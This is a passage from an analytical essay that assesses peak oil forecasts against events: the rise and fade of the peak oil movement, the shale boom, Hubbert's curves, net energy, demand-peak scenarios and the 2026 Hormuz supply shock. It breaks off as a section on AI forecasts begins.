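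The warning about substitutes has held up best. Sorrell and colleagues pointed out that a peak in conventional oil would cause a peak in total liquid fuels only if other sources couldn't replace it quickly enough. They called those sources critically important but left them out of the report's scope, so its dates for the peak could not show whether fuel would run short. They still expected replacing conventional oil to be difficult, partly because an earlier American study had recommended starting twenty years before the peak.

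Brandt also argued that a forecast of depletion without substitution gives an unrealistic picture of future energy supply. He expected conventional oil to decline while other sources grew. By his count, unconventional production already exceeded 2 million barrels a day. His list, which did not include tight oil, covered oil from Canadian tar sands, Venezuelan heavy oil, American oil recovered with steam or carbon dioxide, and small amounts of fuel made from coal, gas and oil shale.

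## The peak oil movement, 2004 to 2013

While Nehring and Brandt were testing the curve method, a movement grew around its forecasts. At its height, the movement had an international association, a busy website, a caucus in Congress and its own genre of novels. Some followers stockpiled goods, changed jobs or bought land because they expected industrial society to collapse. By the end of 2013, most of the organised movement had faded.

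### From an email list to conferences

John Michael Greer, later one of the movement's best-known writers, joined an email list called Running On Empty in 1998. He recalls in Ecosophia's *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil* that it was almost the only place where people discussed the gap between oil discoveries and consumption. Common Dreams (2015) also dates the modern movement to 1998, when Campbell and Laherrère published their article, and credits Campbell with the term "peak oil".

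Few people took an interest in peak oil until oil became expensive. One contributor to The Oil Drum, the movement's main website, had worked in the British oil industry since 2001 but first heard of peak oil from outside the industry. In *Looking in the rear view mirror* (Resilience, 2011), the contributor recalls that awareness hardly grew before 2004, when prices rose clearly above their usual range.

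The Oil Drum opened in March 2005. One of its founders, an academic who had spent years studying how to make holes in rock, explains in *To Forbes* (2013) that the project began with irritation at technically wrong press articles. Volunteers wrote the site's articles. According to Investing Daily's *A Fond Farewell to The Oil Drum*, people turned to the site for answers whenever oil prices spiked, and mainstream journalists often quoted its contributors.

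In May 2006 the University of Maryland sponsored a peak oil conference in Washington. Until then, according to Resilience's *Peaksters on the Potomac* (2006), interest in peak oil had been mostly confined to "internet conspiracy buffs", church basement meetings and geologists arguing over statistics. By 2009 Greer, the head of a modern Druid order, was speaking at a conference of ASPO, the association Campbell had founded. He sat among professors and politicians.

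Greer thought Richard Heinberg's *The Party's Over* and James Howard Kunstler's *The Long Emergency* did the most to reach general readers. The Transition Town movement was more practical. According to Greer's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Resilience, 2016), its members drew up plans for life after the peak and asked town governments to adopt them, so the plans would be ready when everyone else noticed the problem.

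### Who answered the surveys

The best evidence about the movement's ordinary followers comes from Matthew Schneider-Mayerson. *National Decline as the End of the World* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2013) draws on two surveys, of 1,000 and 600 people, and three years of fieldwork. He turned this research into a book, *Peak Oil* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2015).

Three reviewers report Schneider-Mayerson's detailed results. Most of the figures below come from Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), by Frank Kaminski, who shared the movement's views. The figures on politics come from Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson “Peak Oil Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture”*, a hostile critique by someone who had been in the movement since 2000. The figures on meeting other peakists and on survivalism come from *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil* (2021), by the sociologist Maxime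 Bello.

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| Were men | 75 to 80% |
| Were white | 89 to 91% |
| Called themselves liberal | 29% |
| Called themselves very liberal | 27% |
| Called themselves conservative | 7% |
| Had never met another peakist in person | More than half |
| Had stockpiled goods | Nearly 75% |
| Had cut down on driving | 53% |
| Had bought more fuel-efficient cars | 32% |
| Had changed occupation | About 20% |
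| Had done nothing to prepare | 11% |
| Agreed that most responses to peak oil were a form of survivalism | More than a third |

They shared the belief that an oil shortage would soon bring down industrial society, including the United States. Some hoped for a gentle move to simpler, more local lives, while others expected violence, famine and epidemics. Many even wanted industrial civilisation to end, according to Yale-NUS College's *Peak Oil*, partly because that would force people to stop burning fossil fuels. In another survey, published by Resilience, respondents were gloomy about the world but optimistic about their own lives.

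Some of the most dramatic behaviour was rare. Schneider-Mayerson mentions peakists who left their partners over their beliefs, and Bello gives the number as twenty-six. Even if they all came from the smaller survey, they made up about 4 percent of it. Half of them had never met another peakist.

The percentages describe the readers of two blogs. Schneider-Mayerson thanks Kunstler and Kathy McMahon for posting links to one of his surveys on their sites. Kunstler wrote about the collapse of industrial society. McMahon was a clinical psychologist who wrote as "Peak Shrink", and Leigh Ferrara's profile describes her as an online advice columnist for people "freaked out" about the coming crisis. Recruiting through these sites probably drew respondents who were more worried than most people.

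The surveys therefore probably overstate how many peakists expected collapse and how many had prepared for it. They may also overstate how isolated peakists were, since those who met others at meetings had less need of a blog. People who felt strongly were probably also more willing to fill in a questionnaire. A sample of 1,000 keeps random error small but doesn't reduce this kind of bias. The critic at Energy Skeptic, after about fifteen years in the movement, had never heard of McMahon and asked why the study included so little about Campbell, Deffeyes and the other scientists.

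This matters most for Schneider-Mayerson's main argument, that left-wing peakists responded as lone survivalists instead of organising. Kaminski objects that the book never mentions Roscoe Bartlett, the Republican congressman who founded the Congressional Peak Oil Caucus in 2005 with the Democrat Tom Udall. Energy Skeptic adds that San Francisco, Portland and Oakland had peak oil task forces, and that Denver's mayor gave a keynote at ASPO's 2005 conference there. A survey of Kunstler's and McMahon's readers would miss most of this. But Schneider-Mayerson also interviewed peakists, read their forums and visited their gatherings. Energy Skeptic also partly supports him, conceding that Transition Towns achieved little in most American cities and recalling that most people who came to the Oakland meetings never returned.

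Schneider-Mayerson's estimate of the movement's size is rough. In 2013 he wrote that over 200,000 Americans had adopted the ideology between 2005 and 2010. Kaminski reports the book's figure as "in the hundreds of thousands", and Yale-NUS College, where Schneider-Mayerson later taught, gives over 100,000. A survey of people who follow a link can't measure how many others share their views. If 200,000 is about right, roughly one American in 1,500 was a peakist.

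### A plateau and a price spike

For several years the data seemed to prove the peakists right. World crude production fell from 73.9 million barrels a day in 2005 to 73.5 million in 2006 and 73.2 million in 2007, according to US government figures reproduced by Fabius Maximus. Production fell while the price was climbing towards its 2008 record, which suggested that producers couldn't pump more oil.

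That was a reasonable question, but production could have stayed flat for three years while prices rose either because it had reached a geological limit or because new wells weren't ready yet, as happened after the first oil shock.

Stuart Staniford, who tracked the plateau for The Oil Drum, often fitted curves to the data and was careful to say that they weren't forecasts. But the curves showed growth falling below zero, and the contributor who looked back in 2011 admits that charts like these "made it seem obvious that we'd hit the ceiling". In November 2007 Staniford began to lean towards expecting a clear decline in total liquid fuels by sometime in 2008, though he said he wasn't certain. Production rose in 2008 from 85.1 to 86.5 million barrels a day.

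The 2011 contributor had made a bolder forecast in 2006, writing in a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry that falling world production would be "self-evident by 2010". The contributor considered this forecast conservative. World crude production in 2010 was 74.7 million barrels a day, slightly higher than in 2005.

The contributor admitted the mistake and looked for its causes, which few peakists did in public. One cause was that high prices had brought marginal fields into production after a delay, and the other was that existing fields were declining more slowly than many had feared. Sam Foucher and J. Michael Bodell, also writing on The Oil Drum, had compared new capacity with actual production and calculated that existing fields were declining by 3.4 to 3.6 percent a year, at the low end of published estimates. Their careful analysis made the outlook less alarming.

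But the contributor also judged the movement "very close to the mark overall in raising awareness". This is a much easier test than forecasting production, and a movement can pass it even if its forecasts are wrong.

### Veterans and economists

The same 2011 article proposes a medal for Campbell and Laherrère, and "a slap in the face" for everyone who had ignored them. Peakists admired these veterans and relied on them. The Senate submission used Campbell's model for one forecast and a list of large oil projects compiled by Chris Skrebowski, a trade magazine editor, for another. The best field data was available only in an expensive database, so most readers had to trust somebody. But they didn't all trust the veterans equally. The 2011 contributor had been much less certain about the date of the peak than Deffeyes.

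There is better evidence that peakists dismissed economists as a group. The 2011 article mocks "neo-liberal economists" for predicting the future with rulers, although the movement had itself embraced Deffeyes's straight line. Six years later, Kaminski was still writing about the "standard folly of cornucopian economists", who supposedly believed that social and economic factors could magically create oil. In *Response to Robert Jensen query on intellectual and emotional*, a San Diego activist recalls having "studiously avoided economics" in college.

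Some of this hostility had a basis. When the consultancy CERA attacked peak oil in a 2006 report, Kurt Cobb replied on his blog Resource Insights (2006) that CERA hadn't dealt with possible bottlenecks in producing oil from sands and shale, and had just assumed that technology would overcome them. He also complained that CERA accused peakists of saying oil was running out, when they were predicting a decline in the rate of production. Both were fair points. Official forecasters also gave peakists reasons for distrust. In 2004 the International Energy Agency, which advises rich oil-importing countries, forecast world production of 121 million barrels a day in 2030. Over the next several years it cut that forecast by more than 20 million.

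The agency's shorter-term forecast did better. In 2008 it projected 96 million barrels a day of liquid fuels for 2015, and production reached 97.9 million in the third quarter of 2015. Fabius Maximus cites this as a reason to listen to professional institutions, but concedes that some of the accuracy was accidental, because the agency hadn't foreseen the recession. The agency's price forecast was too high.

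Peakists ignored economists, which left a gap in their theory. Greer later wrote that most of the movement had never examined its assumption that geology would determine how fast the remaining oil came out of the ground. They expected production to fall and prices to keep rising. Instead, consumers and producers responded to high prices much as they had in the early 1980s, and prices fell. Greer says he began warning about this in April 2007 and wasn't the first, but by then the movement was too invested in its predictions to listen.

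### What people wanted from the forecast

People with very different politics used peak oil to support their views. A writer in New Politics, a left-wing journal, expected the end of cheap oil to shatter Americans' faith in endless expansion and expose suburbs and industrial farming as unsustainable. In February 2003, the San Diego activist built a speech against the Iraq war around peak oil. On the other side, The Argument's *The postliberal war on economics* describes a critic of liberalism who thought liberal society was "against nature" and ought not to have worked, and who saw peak oil as evidence.

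These examples show that people used the forecast to support things they already believed, but not that anyone believed the forecast for that reason. Someone who already opposes suburbs may pay more attention to arguments against them, and some of those arguments may be good. To show bias, a critic would need evidence that peakists accepted weaker arguments when they liked the conclusion.

Critics and peakists both guessed at why people accepted or rejected the forecasts. Spiked's *A fit of peak* (2007) attributed peak oil's appeal to a mindset that "cannot believe that the future holds anything but disaster". Among peakists, McMahon invented a mock diagnosis, "Panglossian Disorder", for people who wouldn't face the bad news, and Kaminski thought peakists expected a grim future because they were willing to follow the evidence to its logical conclusion.

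Schneider-Mayerson has more evidence than any of them, but his claims go beyond it. He argues that peakists took American supremacy and endless growth so much for granted that failed wars and a recession looked to them like the end of the world. His surveys show that many peakists expected national decline. But someone who became convinced of peak oil first would also expect decline, so the surveys can't easily show that this expectation caused the belief in peak oil.

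### From a peak to a collapse

Toby Hemenway published an article suggesting that peak oil might bring "merely" widespread unemployment and hardship, and hundreds of people wrote to call him naive or a cornucopian. They objected only to his doubt that the peak would bring collapse. Hemenway (2010) describes their response in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay he first wrote in 2006. He also recalls that Deffeyes displayed the words "war", "famine", "pestilence" and "death" during his talks.

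A peak leads to collapse only if production then falls quickly, prices rise faster than people can adapt, substitutes arrive too late and governments fail to ration what is left. Greer writes that even the movement's optimists expected production to fall and prices to soar, and that they differed from the pessimists mainly in thinking the price shock would push governments into a transition in time.

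Many peakists treated the whole sequence, from finite oil to catastrophe, as a single fact. In Resilience's *Stages of peak oil awareness* (2010), McMahon wrote that peak oil was no more a "theory" or a "belief" than the chair her reader was sitting on. The claim that oil is finite is nearly that certain, but her readers were worried about what would happen after the peak. Some descriptions of peak oil even included the consequences in the definition. The publisher of Schneider-Mayerson's book describes it as the moment when production peaks and a series of economic, social and political catastrophes accompanies the decline. Anyone who starts from that definition will treat evidence for a peak as evidence for catastrophe.

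The most extreme believers in peak oil looked forward to collapse. Resilience's *Peak freaks*, a sarcastic report on three gatherings, describes believers at one of them, the Petrocollapse Conference, who expected mass death and then a new society living in harmony with nature. The conference's opening speaker criticised other peak oil figures for advocating policy reforms.

Hemenway traced all this to the Judeo-Christian story of suffering, death and rebirth, which he thought people turn to in anxious times. In *Disaster Movies and the 'Peak Oil' Movement*, Schneider-Mayerson (2013) argues that disaster films taught peakists to imagine change as sudden and explosive. In his sample, 78 percent had seen *Independence Day* and 75 percent had seen *Mad Max*. But *Independence Day* was one of the biggest hits of the 1990s, so these figures are weak evidence without a comparison group of non-peakists.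 His better evidence is that many respondents said such films had influenced their thinking about the future.

Neither explanation shows whether collapse was likely, and Hemenway acknowledged that the believers in apocalypse might be right this time. A writer in Resilience's *Apocalypse always* (2006) complained that Daniel Yergin of CERA responded to new evidence by repeating that the world had already "run out of oil" about five times.

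Greer was part of the movement but disagreed with those who believed in sudden collapse. He expected an uneven decline lasting many generations, in which each crisis would set off a massive and at least temporarily successful search for new liquid fuels. In *Waiting for the Millennium, part 1* (Resilience, 2010), he wrote that hardly a week passed without one message insisting that humanity was headed for the stars and another that civilisation was about to blow itself to pieces.

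His view fits what happened after 2008 much better than sudden collapse does. It is also much harder to refute, because almost any run of bad news counts as part of a decline that lasts for centuries. His dated forecasts, which can be checked, did less well. He expected an energy crisis in about 2022 and later explained that the Covid pandemic had taken its place. In 2010 he thought the movement might be about to go mainstream.

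### Why it ended

On 3 July 2013 The Oil Drum's board announced that the site would stop publishing new articles at the end of the month. The board said this was because the site couldn't attract enough good articles and was expensive to run (The Oil Drum, 2013). The announcement drew more than 700 comments, according to Outside the Beltway's *“Peak Oil” Blog Signing Off*, and some readers suggested a donation button.

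Many outsiders thought the real reason The Oil Drum closed was that fracking was producing oil peakists hadn't expected, but former contributors disagreed. Peak Energy's *A Farewell To The Oil Drum* (2013) attributes its writer's departure from the site to a job change, two house moves, a divorce and children, and to a "general depletion of interest" after more than five years on one topic.

The outsiders' explanation is too simple. The site closed about a year before oil prices collapsed in 2014, so cheap oil can't have closed it. Schneider-Mayerson thought the movement was over by 2011, when crude production was only about 1 percent higher than in 2005. The contributors' explanation is also incomplete, because every volunteer site loses writers to jobs and children, and a successful one replaces them. It must have been harder to recruit writers to explain an imminent decline that had repeatedly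 failed to occur, even if nobody gave that as a reason for leaving.

In 2016 Greer mostly blamed the movement itself for its end. He said its members had been so sure that events would soon prove them right that they made no plans for being ignored. ASPO's American branch opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before securing the money to keep the office going. Greer thought failed predictions alone wouldn't have ended the movement, since Americans forgive economists and pundits for theirs, but that waiting to be proved right had left it with nothing to do.

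About nine years later he blamed the donors. He wrote that word had spread that the money was running out, and that anyone who wanted more of it had better talk about climate change. He also wondered whether some of it had come from the US government. He offered no documents for any of this, and it fits poorly with his earlier essay, in which he wrote that, as far as he knew, ASPO's American branch had never got money from rich donors. His first account is more convincing because it rests on things the organisations did in public.

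Some of the movement turned to climate change. The Post Carbon Institute, a peak oil organisation, took over the news site Energy Bulletin, renamed it Resilience, and moved towards general environmentalism. Bello reports that individual believers made the same shift. When Schneider-Mayerson surveyed peakists again, after shale oil had begun to postpone the expected decline, only 10 percent had come to doubt their belief, and the others now expected catastrophe from climate change. The true share of doubters was probably higher, since people who had lost interest in peak oil were less likely to fill in another questionnaire about it.

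## Shale oil and what was left of the claim, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 American crude oil production fell to about 5 million barrels a day, its lowest level since the 1940s. It then rose for most of the next seventeen years because companies had learned to produce tight oil. The increase ended the long decline that had made Hubbert famous and helped push world production past the peaks that Campbell, Deffeyes and others had announced. Some peakists then defended narrower claims, one of which is partly right.

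### How tight oil became profitable

Oil hardly moves through shale, and a vertical well passes through only a few metres of it. A horizontal well runs along the layer, often for two or three kilometres. The crew then pumps in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open, so the oil has only a short way to travel. Output typically falls by more than half in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. But a well takes only weeks to drill, and it earns most of its money early.

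None of this paid when oil cost $20 a barrel, but it did at around $100, the price from 2011 to the middle of 2014. The same methods had also produced a glut of natural gas by 2009, which made gas cheap and led drillers to move their rigs to oil. Low interest rates let them borrow heavily, and many spent more than they earned for years.

American crude production had peaked at about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970. It reached 10.96 million in 2018, and EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019) attributes the growth mainly to horizontal drilling and fracturing. If natural gas liquids count as oil, production passed its old record in 2014, according to the Vehicle Technologies Office's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019). Crude production was 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, the latest full year reported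 in EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

American oil production responded slowly to high prices at first. Oil became clearly expensive in 2004, but American production didn't start rising until 2009 and didn't pass its 1970 record until 2018. Anyone who checked in 2007 would have found that high prices weren't bringing out more American oil.

Now that the shale industry exists, it can respond faster to higher prices. Rigzone's *USA Oil Output Expected to Average 14MM Bpd in 2027* quotes the EIA's view that shale producers need "several months" to raise supply after a price rise. The war in the Middle East tested this in 2026. American oil averaged $84 a barrel through August, up from $65 in 2025, while producers in the two main basins of the Permian region needed $63 to $69 to cover their costs. Yet national output in the first half of 2026 was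 only 0.3 million barrels a day higher than a year earlier. About 0.2 million of that came from the Gulf of Mexico, mostly from large projects that had started up before the war. The EIA forecasts that Permian output for the whole year will be 3 percent higher than in 2025.

Output depends on efficiency as well as price. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) describes how companies produced more in 2025 with fewer rigs and fewer new wells because they had become more efficient.

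Tight oil's share of the growth in world oil supply depends on whether oil means crude alone or all liquid fuels. The United States produced about 9 million barrels of tight oil a day in 2024, according to energyai's *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, a summary of the International Energy Agency's yearly report. In 2005 it produced less than half a million. World crude production rose by about 8 million barrels a day over the same period, from 74 to 82 million, which is slightly less than the increase in US tight oil. Total liquid fuel supply rose by about 18 million, and tight oil supplied nearly half of that.

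The new oil eventually brought down the price. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $112 a barrel in June 2014 to below $50 in January 2015 and about $30 a year later. OPEC had decided in November 2014 not to cut production to support the price.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The main parts of shale oil technology all existed by 2005. Companies had been fracturing wells since the late 1940s and drilling horizontal ones commercially since the 1980s. In the late 1990s, after almost two decades of trying, a Texas gas company called Mitchell Energy found a cheap water-based mixture that could fracture the Barnett Shale. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and used the mixture in horizontal wells. Companies in Montana had been producing oil from the Bakken rock formation with fractured horizontal wells since 2000.

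At least one scientist, the US Geological Survey geochemist Leigh Price, had expected a great deal from the Bakken. In a paper still unpublished when he died in 2000, he argued that the formation had generated hundreds of billions of barrels of oil and that companies might recover as much as half. He was right that the Bakken mattered, but far too optimistic about how much oil it would produce. The Survey had estimated in 1995 that 151 million barrels were recoverable. In 2008 it raised that estimate to about 3.65 billion, roughly 24 times as much.

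A well-informed person in 2005 could therefore have known that the method worked for gas in Texas and for oil in one corner of Montana. It was much less clear whether the method would work for oil on a large scale. Oil flows less easily than gas, and many engineers doubted that it would move through such tiny cracks in useful amounts.

Economists did not predict the scale of the shale boom any better. The EIA's 2009 outlook projected that American crude production would rise to about 7.4 million barrels a day in 2030, but it was already 8.8 million in 2014. By 2012 the official forecasters had recognized the growth, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the United States to become the world's largest oil producer before 2020. They still did not foresee the fall in the price. In June 2014 the EIA forecast that Brent would average $102 a barrel in 2015, but it averaged $52.

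That miss may have been partly avoidable. The economists Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian later calculated that a statistical model could have predicted more than half of the price fall using data available in June 2014. They had some benefit of hindsight, however, because they knew which episode they wanted to explain.

Adelman's theory that growing knowledge works against depletion fits the shale boom well, but nobody could have used it to predict which rock would yield oil, or when. Economists who said in 2005 that "something will turn up" were right but had hardly made a forecast. The peakists could have done better without knowing anything about shale. They knew that a lot of oil lay in rocks that nobody could yet exploit profitably, that estimates for old fields kept growing, and that the price had risen sharply. Given those facts, they should have forecast a wide range of dates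 for the peak, with a substantial chance that production would keep growing for decades.

### Hubbert's final score

Hubbert was right about the 1970 peak, but his curves were far too low for later production. The United States produced 4.5 billion barrels in 2019. Deming calculates that this was more than thirteen times what Hubbert's main curve implied and more than six times what his higher curve implied. Cumulative production was close to 260 billion barrels by the end of 2025, already above Hubbert's higher estimate of 200 billion for ultimate production.

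Hubbert's defenders can fairly reply that he never meant to forecast shale, and his higher curve describes the older onshore fields quite well. In 2025 the United States produced about 11.3 million barrels a day outside Alaska and the federal waters of the Gulf. Subtracting roughly 9 million of tight oil leaves a little over 2 million, or about 0.8 billion barrels a year. Hubbert's curve was at just under 0.75 billion in 2019, going by Deming's ratio.

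But this test is far too generous to Hubbert. It leaves out the whole Gulf, although he had included 20 billion barrels of offshore oil in his estimate, and it removes most of the country's production because he didn't expect it. Nobody planning American energy policy could have known in advance which production to exclude.

### Did conventional oil peak?

The best remaining defence of the world forecasts is that they were about conventional oil, whose production did stop growing in about 2005. Official statements partly support this. In its 2010 outlook, the IEA said that crude production had peaked at 70 million barrels a day in 2006 and would never regain that level. Its figure excluded natural gas liquids and unconventional oil. The 2018 outlook moved the peak of conventional crude to 2008, at 69.5 million barrels a day, and reported a fall of about 2.5 million since then.

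A rough calculation shows how much depends on the definition. The figures below are in millions of barrels a day, rounded from official statistics.

| What counts as oil | 2005 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liquid fuels | 85 | 100 | 103 |
| Crude oil, including light liquids from gas wells (condensate) | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| The same, without US tight oil | 73.5 | 76.5 | 73 |
| The same, without US tight oil or Canadian oil sands | 72.5 | 73.5 | 69.5 |

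Under the first two definitions, production did not peak in 2005 or 2006. Under the narrowest one, production in 2018 was slightly higher than in 2005, and by 2024 it was about 4 percent lower. The IEA found an earlier peak because it used a stricter definition that also excludes condensate. Excluding deepwater and polar oil, as Campbell often did, makes an early peak even more likely.

Even the fall by 2024 is weak evidence of depletion. Saudi Arabia, Russia and their partners were holding back several million barrels a day that year to support the price. They began to restore that production in 2025, and total supply rose quickly. Conventional producers had also lost customers to tight oil. Without American tight oil, the price would have been higher, and other countries would probably have pumped more conventional oil.

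Conventional oil production has therefore been roughly flat for twenty years. Campbell and Laherrère deserve some credit, because most official forecasters in 1998 expected it to keep growing strongly. But the two men had forecast a decline, and they thought it would matter because other sources could not be developed quickly enough. Their claim about substitutes failed, and without it a peak in conventional oil matters mostly to oil companies and geologists.

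### Net energy

Another defence accepts that production has grown, but holds that it takes more and more energy to get the oil. Net energy is what remains after subtracting the energy spent on drilling, pumping and so on. Charles Hall, an American ecologist, popularised a ratio called energy return on investment, or EROI:

EROI = energy produced / energy spent producing it

The share of the energy left for everyone else is then:

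Net share = 1 − 1/EROI

At an energy return on investment (EROI) of 100, the net share, meaning the energy left after subtracting what was used to produce it, is 99 percent. At 20 it is 95 percent, at 5 it is 80 percent, and at 2 it is half. The ratio can therefore fall a long way with little effect, but below about 5 each further drop sharply reduces the net share. Peakists call this the net energy cliff. At a ratio of 1, an oil field would use as much energy as it yielded. NZAE's *Whatever happened to Peak Oil?*, a retrospective from New Zealand's association of economists, describes this as the point at which peak oil theory expected physical exhaustion.

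Hall and two colleagues estimated in 2009 that the ratio of energy produced to energy used in production had fallen from 35 in 1999 to 18 in 2006 for the world's oil and gas. That drop reduced the share of energy left after production only from 97 to 94 percent. The supply of liquid fuels grew from 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 108 million in early 2026. Net supply would have stayed flat only if the ratio had fallen to about 4. The true threshold is somewhat higher because part of the growth came from natural gas liquids, which contain less energy per barrel than crude.

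Some estimates come close to that. Louis Delannoy and three colleagues calculated in 2021 that producing oil already consumed the equivalent of 15.5 percent of the energy it yielded, or one unit for about every 6.5 produced, and that this share would rise to half by 2050. The 15.5 percent figure estimates conditions at the time, but the 2050 figure extrapolates a trend for thirty years. It has the same weakness as earlier peak oil forecasts, because it depends on companies' choices about which oil to produce and how to produce it.

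Critics also object that the ratio depends on which energy inputs are counted. Suppose a field yields 100 units of energy and uses 5 on site, giving a ratio of 20. Adding 5 units for making the steel and cement lowers the ratio to 10, and adding another 10 for transport and refining lowers it to 5. Because studies count different inputs, their ratios are often impossible to compare.

The measure also treats all energy as equally useful. A company that burns cheap gas at a remote field to produce oil may be acting sensibly even at a poor ratio, since it can sell the oil and might have no way to sell the gas. Economists prefer to measure cost in money, which includes fuel and everything else. Permian producers can cover their costs at less than $70 a barrel, which would be surprising if energy use were about to make production impractical. But cheap gas could keep costs down even when producers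 use a lot of energy, so net energy still matters. It would become a serious limit if the average ratio fell to 3 or 4.

### Laherrère's forecast for 2020

In 2015, with the shale boom well under way, Laherrère forecast that production of all liquids, not just conventional oil, would peak in about 2020 at roughly 94 million barrels a day. This forecast was easier to test than most of the earlier ones, because it gave a date and a production level, and its broad definition of oil left little room for excuses.

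Oil production fell sharply in 2020 because people travelled less during the pandemic, and it recovered as travel resumed. It took about three years to pass its previous high, so for a while the predicted date of the peak looked correct.

Laherrère's estimate of the peak's height was far too low. Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* gives the agency's figures for April 2026, when war had closed the main export route from the Persian Gulf. World supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, from about 108 million to 95.1 million. Even during this disruption, the largest in the history of the oil market, the world was producing more than Laherrère had expected at the peak. The IEA's count includes biofuels and the volume that oil gains during refining, which Laherrère may have treated differently, but those two items come to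 about 6 million barrels a day, less than half of the error.

### A peak caused by falling demand

Many forecasters now expect oil production to peak because people will want less of it. Electric cars, more efficient engines and climate policy would leave oil in the ground that companies could have produced. NZAE expects falling demand to lower prices, as producers rush to sell their oil before it becomes worthless. Peakists expected prices to rise, because scarcity makes the remaining oil more valuable.

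Forecasters of peak demand have also announced the peak too early. NZAE's article reported that world consumption had reached a maximum in 2018, but noted that it was too soon to know whether this was the final peak. Consumption has since exceeded the 2018 level. BP's 2020 outlook included two scenarios in which consumption never regained its 2019 level, but actual consumption regained that level in 2023.

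The IEA's position has shifted too. In its 2024 outlook, demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. In the 2025 edition, the IEA restored a scenario based only on policies already in force. Demand in that scenario rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). OPEC, whose members would like demand to keep growing, expected 123 million.

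The agency calls these scenarios rather than forecasts, which is reasonable because each depends on what governments do. It also means that nobody can score them against actual outcomes, as people can with Laherrère's forecasts. A reader who wants to know when demand will peak has to judge which policies are likely, because the IEA doesn't give probabilities.

There is better evidence for a demand peak than there was for the old supply peak, because the substitutes are already on sale. But a demand forecast can fail for similar reasons. When oil is cheap, people drive more and are slower to switch to electric cars, just as companies drilled more when oil was expensive.

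### The Hormuz shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026, war broke out in the Middle East, and tankers largely stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it. The average from March to May was 2.7 million, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). North Sea crude for prompt delivery reached a record $144 a barrel in early April.

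The disruption came from war rather than depletion, though a peakist from 2005 would have recognised the headlines. Before the war, the IEA had expected supply in 2026 to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day. The Gulf's oil was still in the ground or in storage tanks, so exports recovered when companies found ways to move it. New export routes could not have revived exhausted fields in six months. By October, Gulf producers were exporting 15 million barrels of crude a day, more than 80 percent of the pre-war level, even though fighting had resumed, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*.

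Futures prices suggest that traders also saw the shortage as temporary. The price of oil for immediate delivery more than doubled, while Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, peaked at just over 60 percent above their pre-war level. Traders who expected a lasting shortage would have had more reason to bid up later deliveries too. Traders can be wrong, as they were in early 2014, so futures prices are only supporting evidence.

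The Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply by November, according to an IEA count reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. That is about four weeks of world consumption. Much of it is oil that companies never pumped, which leaves more to produce later.

The shock does provide some evidence about the peakists' other claim, that industrial society could not survive a fall in oil supply. The Energy Watch Group had forecast a decline of several percent a year. In 2026 the world lost about 12 percent of its supply in two months, and there was no general collapse. Several things filled the gap. Governments agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, their largest release ever. Saudi Arabia sent more oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, where exports from the port of Yanbu rose from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day.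 China, which had been filling its storage tanks before the war, cut its crude imports by 40 percent. American exports reached a record.

People also used less oil. World demand in May was 5.8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. The IEA repeatedly lowered its forecast for the whole year, from growth of 0.85 million barrels a day in February to a fall of 0.42 million in May, 1.1 million in June and 1.6 million in August. In July it still expected demand to recover in 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*.

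This was an easier test than the decades-long decline the peakists had in mind. Stocks can cover a gap for months but not for decades, and the world began the crisis with unusually large stocks. Even so, in late May the head of the IEA warned that markets could enter a "red zone" in July and August if the strait stayed closed. On the other hand, a slow decline would give people years to adapt, and in 2026 they had weeks. The episode counts strongly against the idea that any large fall in supply quickly leads to collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent fall.

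It also showed how much still depends on oil. The damage was greatest in Asia, which normally buys about 80 percent of the oil that passes through the strait. Diesel remained scarce in the autumn, when the Gulf's exports of refined products were still about half their pre-war level. The war also threatened to raise food prices, because more than 30 percent of the world's trade in urea, a fertiliser, normally passes through Hormuz. The peakists were right that transport and farming would be vulnerable to a loss of oil, though wrong about what would cause the loss.

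The longer-term response may look like the one after 1973. Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, has said that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification (Evans, 2026). The change in government policy he was describing had only just begun, and the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* hardly differ from the previous year's. The agency put the possible effects of the crisis in a separate case, in which governments speed up electrification and save more energy.

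In that case, world oil demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million under the policies governments have set out. If the risks to shipping persist, the need for oil shipments through Hormuz could shrink from 20 million barrels a day before the war to less than 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The Middle East would still be the world's largest oil exporter.

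## AI forecasts against events, 2000 to 2026

AI forecasts have a much shorter scored record than peak oil forecasts. Most of those that anyone has checked date from 2016 or later, and nearly all are about AI capabilities. When they were wrong, it was usually because AI improved faster than forecasters expected. The main exceptions are some company leaders' promises and many forecasts about politics.

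### Nanotechnology by 2010

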